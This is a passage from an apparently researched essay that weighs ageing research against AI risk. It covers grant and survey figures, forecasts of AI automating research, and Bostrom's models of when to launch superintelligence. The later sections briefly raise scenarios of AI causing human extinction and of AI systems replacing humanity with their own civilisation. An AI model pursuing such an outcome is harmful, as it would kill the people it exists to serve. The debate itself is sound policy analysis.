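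The reader thought this far too great a loss to accept for lowering the risk of permanent totalitarianism from, say, 0.4% to 0.39%. On the assumptions used earlier, whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how long the future is. Two hundred years of deaths from ageing would lose 7.3 trillion QALYs. If permanent totalitarianism would destroy all the value of a million-year future, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points is worth 1 trillion QALYs, and waiting is a mistake. For a ten-million-year future, it is worth 10 trillion, and waiting is better. The reader made up both percentages, so the calculation cannot settle the question, but it explains why longtermists worry about risks that other people dismiss as tiny.

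Nobody is likely to face such a stark choice. Another commenter expected research to add about a year of life at a time, which would let society watch the effects and adjust. The immune-system specialist suggested term limits for more official and academic posts.

Barnett called it crazy that most people he talked to saw only two options, backing the whole of ageing biology or abandoning the subject. A commenter defended them as practising "ruthless prioritisation", arguing that if a cause turns out to be 10% less promising than it looked, it can make sense to cut its budget by far more than 10%, because the money may now do more good elsewhere. Researchers could move too, with laboratory biologists working on defences against pandemics and machine-learning specialists on AI safety. Barnett did not dispute this, but he objected to people rejecting a whole subject because they had rejected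 one way of working on it, which is like dismissing AI safety because a ban on AI would fail.

Linch Zhang made a more specific proposal in August 2020, in a trial exercise for a job at Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes. Asked how to spend the next $1 million of research money within one cause, he chose ageing and recommended studying the social effects of ending it before trying to speed up the biology. He thought it more than 90% likely that large gains in healthy life or lifespan would have big effects on society, but he did not know whether those effects would be good. He wrote the piece in 4.5 hours with little prior knowledge of the field, and thought its main claims had about a 60% chance of still seeming reasonable five years later.

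Putting AI risk first suits a longtermist who cannot tell whether ending ageing would help or harm the far future. It has less appeal on a person-affecting view, because people alive now would die during any delay in ending ageing. But the two kinds of work need not compete, since a million dollars is tiny compared with existing budgets for ageing biology.

### Whether AI risk crowded ageing out

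AI risk could have hurt ageing research by drawing money or people away from it, or by attracting potential supporters before they became interested in ageing.

There is little sign that AI risk drew funding away from ageing research. Barnett searched Open Philanthropy's grants database and found $7.7 million for ageing, the sum of the first three grants to Conboy and Horvath. Criminal justice reform, which also helps people alive now and has nothing to do with AI or the far future, had received $108.6 million, or 14 times as much.

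AI safety received much more money than ageing. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* repeats an estimate from the forum LessWrong that the funder spent about $336 million on AI safety between 2017 and 2024, or 12% of the $2.8 billion it gave away. Coefficient Giving's own count, which includes security and recruiting new people into the field, was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. The two counts probably use different categories, since otherwise 2024 would make up half of the eight-year total.

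AI spending grew fastest after the last ageing grant, in January 2023. If the LessWrong estimate is about right, the funder spent 88% of its money on causes other than AI safety while it was supporting ageing research, and still gave ageing very little. Funding for people alive now is growing too. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (July 2026) announced $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Berger's letter mentions some zero-sum budget decisions between funds, so growth in AI spending may reduce funding for other causes. But even a larger science budget would not have guaranteed more for ageing.

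The evidence that people changed causes is stronger, though it doesn't show that they left ageing research. In a 2019 survey by Rethink Priorities, 42% of effective altruists had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those who changed, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future or catastrophic risks. By 2024, AI risk had risen to tie with global health and poverty as the highest-rated cause, and 35% of respondents called it a top priority, compared with 30% for global health.

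Pedersen and Moss also asked how the movement should divide its resources. On average, respondents gave about 37% to near-term causes that help humans and 35% to longtermist ones. Highly engaged respondents gave the near-term human causes 29.6%, while less engaged respondents gave them 45.8%. Involvement in the movement may change people's minds, or those who already favour longtermism may be more likely to stay. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations. Pedersen and Moss report no ratings for ageing, so we cannot tell from their ratings how many respondents supported it.

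Claire Zabel, who checked part of Open Philanthropy's 2017 research on ageing, now leads a team at Coefficient Giving that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. But Somerville and Youngs, who did the research, stayed in the science programme.

The effective altruist Pablo Stafforini said that some people never became interested in longevity research because making it the top priority requires an unusual mix of views. A person has to reject the common view that death from old age is natural, yet keep the common view that humans alive now matter most. People willing to question ordinary views about death tend to question them about animals and future generations too, so they move on to factory farming or existential risk. People with more conventional views support global health.

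The 2024 survey offers some indirect support. Respondents who were comfortable with interventions with a low probability of success but a high impact, which may include ageing research, tended to rate AI risk higher and global health lower. Stafforini's account also fits Barnett's comparison, because a donor can support criminal justice reform without having an unusual view about death.

Another reason, Ascani suggested, was that the movement had plenty of philosophers, economists and computer scientists but few biologists who could judge ageing projects. He had also met effective altruists who thought the field could rely on self-interested donors. He replied that after ten years the SENS Research Foundation still had less than a tenth of the money it needed. This is a fair answer for SENS but a weaker one for the whole field, given the $1 billion that Open Philanthropy found invested in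 companies in 2017.

If Stafforini is right, AI risk attracted some people who might otherwise have supported ageing research, but so did animal welfare. Without AI risk, many of the longtermists among them would probably have turned to pandemics or nuclear war.

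## The view that AI is the route to ending ageing

Most of the estimates so far assume that human scientists will finish the research on ageing. Some effective altruists expect AI systems to take over that research before biomedicine reaches longevity escape velocity (LEV). If they are right, most of the speed-up from a donation today will disappear.

Suppose that biologists need another 40 years to reach LEV, and that a donation pays for one year of that work in advance. Without AI, the donation brings LEV forward by a year. Now suppose that after 15 years AI systems start doing the research ten times as fast. They would finish the remaining 25 years of work in 2.5 years, or in 2.4 years if the donation has already covered one of them. The donation then brings LEV forward by a tenth of a year, about five weeks.

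Nobody knows which will come first, so a donor has to average the two cases. If AI has an 80% chance of arriving first, the expected gain is 0.28 of a year (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1), and the donation is worth 28% of what it would be if AI were ignored. This discount is modest compared with the uncertainty in the cost estimates. It is decisive only for someone who is nearly sure that AI will come first and will work far faster than people.

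### Which comes first

Ascani discussed this in 2019 with the commenter who had doubted that the TAME trial would bring LEV 3.6 years closer. The commenter was willing to bet that AI would automate research and development before biomedicine reached LEV. Ascani thought AI would take longer, and cited a survey of AI researchers' forecasts. But he accepted the logic, and in a post that January he had already listed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, among the technologies that could overtake every current project on ageing.

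Forecasts from 2026 mostly favour the commenter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel also published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives later dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, expected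 it in 2047.

Biological research would have to progress quickly to end ageing before even the latest of these dates. De Grey hopes for LEV by about 2037, which would be early enough, but Beckstead estimated that, if AI does not transform science first, there is at most a 7% chance of having proven treatments by 2067 that add 25 years.

However, the forecasts are about what AI can do, not when ageing will end. The panel's milestone excludes physical work, and much of the work in a laboratory that keeps old mice is physical. Patel's change of mind came largely from AI's progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but a treatment for ageing can only be checked by giving it to something that ages.

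### Work that AI cannot hurry

Even if AI designs a treatment in an afternoon, doctors still have to test it in people, regulators have to approve it and factories have to make it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to transform medicine, but he doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach the whole world. Matthew Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because the machines also needed large industrial plants for liquefying helium.

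How long trials take depends on how well the treatment works. To detect the effect of a drug that adds one year of life, researchers need many patients and years of follow-up. If a treatment made 80-year-olds as fit as 50-year-olds, a small trial would show this quickly, and most of the remaining delay would come from safety testing and manufacture. Slow trials are therefore more likely to delay weaker AI-developed drugs than real rejuvenation.

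The most important consideration for a donor choosing between ageing projects is how much time an early start would save. Suppose researchers need a ten-year follow-up to learn whether resetting the epigenetic clock helps people live longer. A study started in 2027 would give AI systems the answer in 2037, ten years earlier than one started in 2037. Doing ordinary laboratory work early could save much less time, because AI could repeat a year of it in weeks. Under short AI timelines, long-running studies, stored blood samples and tested measures of ageing therefore look like better purchases than one more candidate drug. They could still lose their value if AI finds the same answers in existing medical records.

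Treatments that arrive before AI ends ageing would also keep their value, and might become more valuable, because they could keep people alive until then. But existing drugs for high blood pressure could do that too, and they need no new research.

Some effective altruists distrust this way of dismissing causes. They argue that if future AI makes today's ageing research pointless by doing it better, it could do the same to today's AI safety research. They add that many problems are political and cleverer research does not solve them. Both arguments support ageing research less than they support other causes. Safety research has to succeed before anyone can trust AI to take it over. Campaigners against factory farming will face companies that also have AI, whereas ageing research mainly lacks knowledge, which is what AI seems most likely to supply.

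### What a year's delay costs

People who expect AI to end ageing disagree about what to do. Some conclude that AI safety is the best longevity work, because a person has to survive the arrival of AI to benefit from it. Others conclude that anyone who slows AI down is causing deaths.

If, for illustration, AI would end ageing immediately, then delaying it by a year would mean 36.5 million more deaths from ageing, about 0.45% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The delay would benefit people alive now, on balance, only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.45 percentage points.

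The threshold depends on the assumptions. The table's figures are in years of life, based on people living 1,000 more years if AI ends ageing and 40 more if it does not.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends ageing at once, and only people now alive count | 0.45 points |
| AI prevents every other cause of death as well | 0.76 points |
| AI has a 50% chance of ending ageing | 0.43 points |
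| AI adds 20 years to each life but does not end ageing | 0.15 points |
| Future people count, and humanity would last another million years | 0.0004 points |

Doubt about whether AI would end ageing has little effect on the threshold. It reduces the expected loss from waiting, but also the expected loss from extinction, since the people killed would have had fewer years ahead of them. If one counts lives rather than years, however, a 50% chance that AI would end ageing halves the threshold, to 0.22 points. Slow adoption also has little effect, as in Ascani's model. Counting future people has a much larger effect, as it did in the comparison of ageing research with AI risk.

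The average also hides a conflict between people now alive. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, so even a tiny gain in AI safety is worth a one-year delay. An 80-year-old with, say, a 5% chance of dying in that year should want a gain of about five percentage points in return for the same delay.

Barnett, who in 2020 urged longtermists to study the end of ageing, now favours speeding AI up. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgements fit the calculation above, in which a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 4.5 points to be justified. His figure of nearly a billion deaths in that decade looks too high, because at today's rate about 620 million people would die from all causes.

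The main dispute is over how much a year of delay would improve safety. Barnett thinks it would help very little. He considers the risk of extinction very low, and argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong, not because anyone paused. One commenter replied that if society learns by living with a technology, faster change gives it less time to learn. Barnett's examples also don't extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it as engineers learn from a plane crash.

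Barnett also rejects the longtermist answer that future generations outweigh everyone now alive. He argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build their own civilisation, whereas an asteroid could leave Earth lifeless. He therefore counts the loss as the deaths of eight billion people, not the loss of the whole future. This argument will mainly persuade readers who think an AI civilisation could be about as valuable as a human one.

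### Bostrom's models

Bostrom reaches a more cautious conclusion than Barnett, though many readers took his paper as a call to hurry. The paper surprised them because in 2003 he had made the classic argument that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up progress. In this paper, he sets future generations aside and asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

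In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. That figure depends on ending ageing. If AI added only 20 years, the same reasoning would put the limit at 33%.

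A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Bostrom therefore adds a risk that falls over time, and finds the best waiting time *t*:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction if AI launches today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, *m* is the yearly death rate before AI, and *n* is the rate afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is only eight months. Long waits make sense when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate pace, because the safety work is soon done if the risk falls very fast, and waiting achieves little if it hardly falls.

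The result is sensitive to the death rate, *m*. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year because a constant rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 years left, but most deaths occur late in life. At 2.5%, about 205 million people would die next year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76%. Using 0.76% in the formula raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer is somewhat lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. Even if only existing people count, much of the apparent urgency comes from assuming a constant death rate of 2.5%.

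His later models also account for factors such as a preference for benefits that come sooner and the chance to test a system before launch. In many of them, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety to improve fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the real system. He does not offer the plan as a policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries.

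Critics objected mainly to what the models leave out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end, and that counting QALYs captures neither wish. Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another reader noted that the models include only death and long life, not outcomes such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

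The mathematician Olle Haggstrom raises the problem of consent in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he does not endorse the narrow view as a whole, but considers it one part of a sensible moral outlook and worth working out separately. One reader then calculated how the answer changes if people care enough about future generations to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. The wait grows from eight months to 11 years, even with the 2.5% death rate. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

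### Ageing research as a reason to wait

If medicine cut deaths from ageing without AGI, people would lose less by waiting for safer AI. In the illustrative calculation, halving those deaths halves the threshold for a year's delay to about 0.22 points. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for AGI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. He told LessWrong readers that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for AI.

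The size of the effect depends on how patient people are. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually, even a fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 lengthens the best pause only moderately, because people still want the other benefits of AI soon. At a 1.5% discount rate, they would wait much longer if the risk remained high. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusions a lot. Bostrom replied that technical progress had been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

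Specialised AI might provide the medicine without the danger. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argued that curing cancer does not require AGI, and that there is a middle ground between racing ahead and stopping. Guy Raveh, commenting on Barnett's essay, proposed speeding up tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett disagreed, predicting that better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing because medicine depends on the wider economy. He also argued that general-purpose AI is risky for the same reason that it is useful. If he is right, there may be no safe way to end ageing sooner. But his argument does not rule out partial gains from specialised tools, which would still reduce the harm from waiting.

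Ageing research probably has only a small effect on AI risk by this route. Companies and governments also race for profit, prestige and military advantage, and longer lives would not remove those motives. The research may also come too late. Treatments now in the laboratory will hardly have changed death rates by 2030, Patel's date, though some might have by 2050, the expert panel's date.
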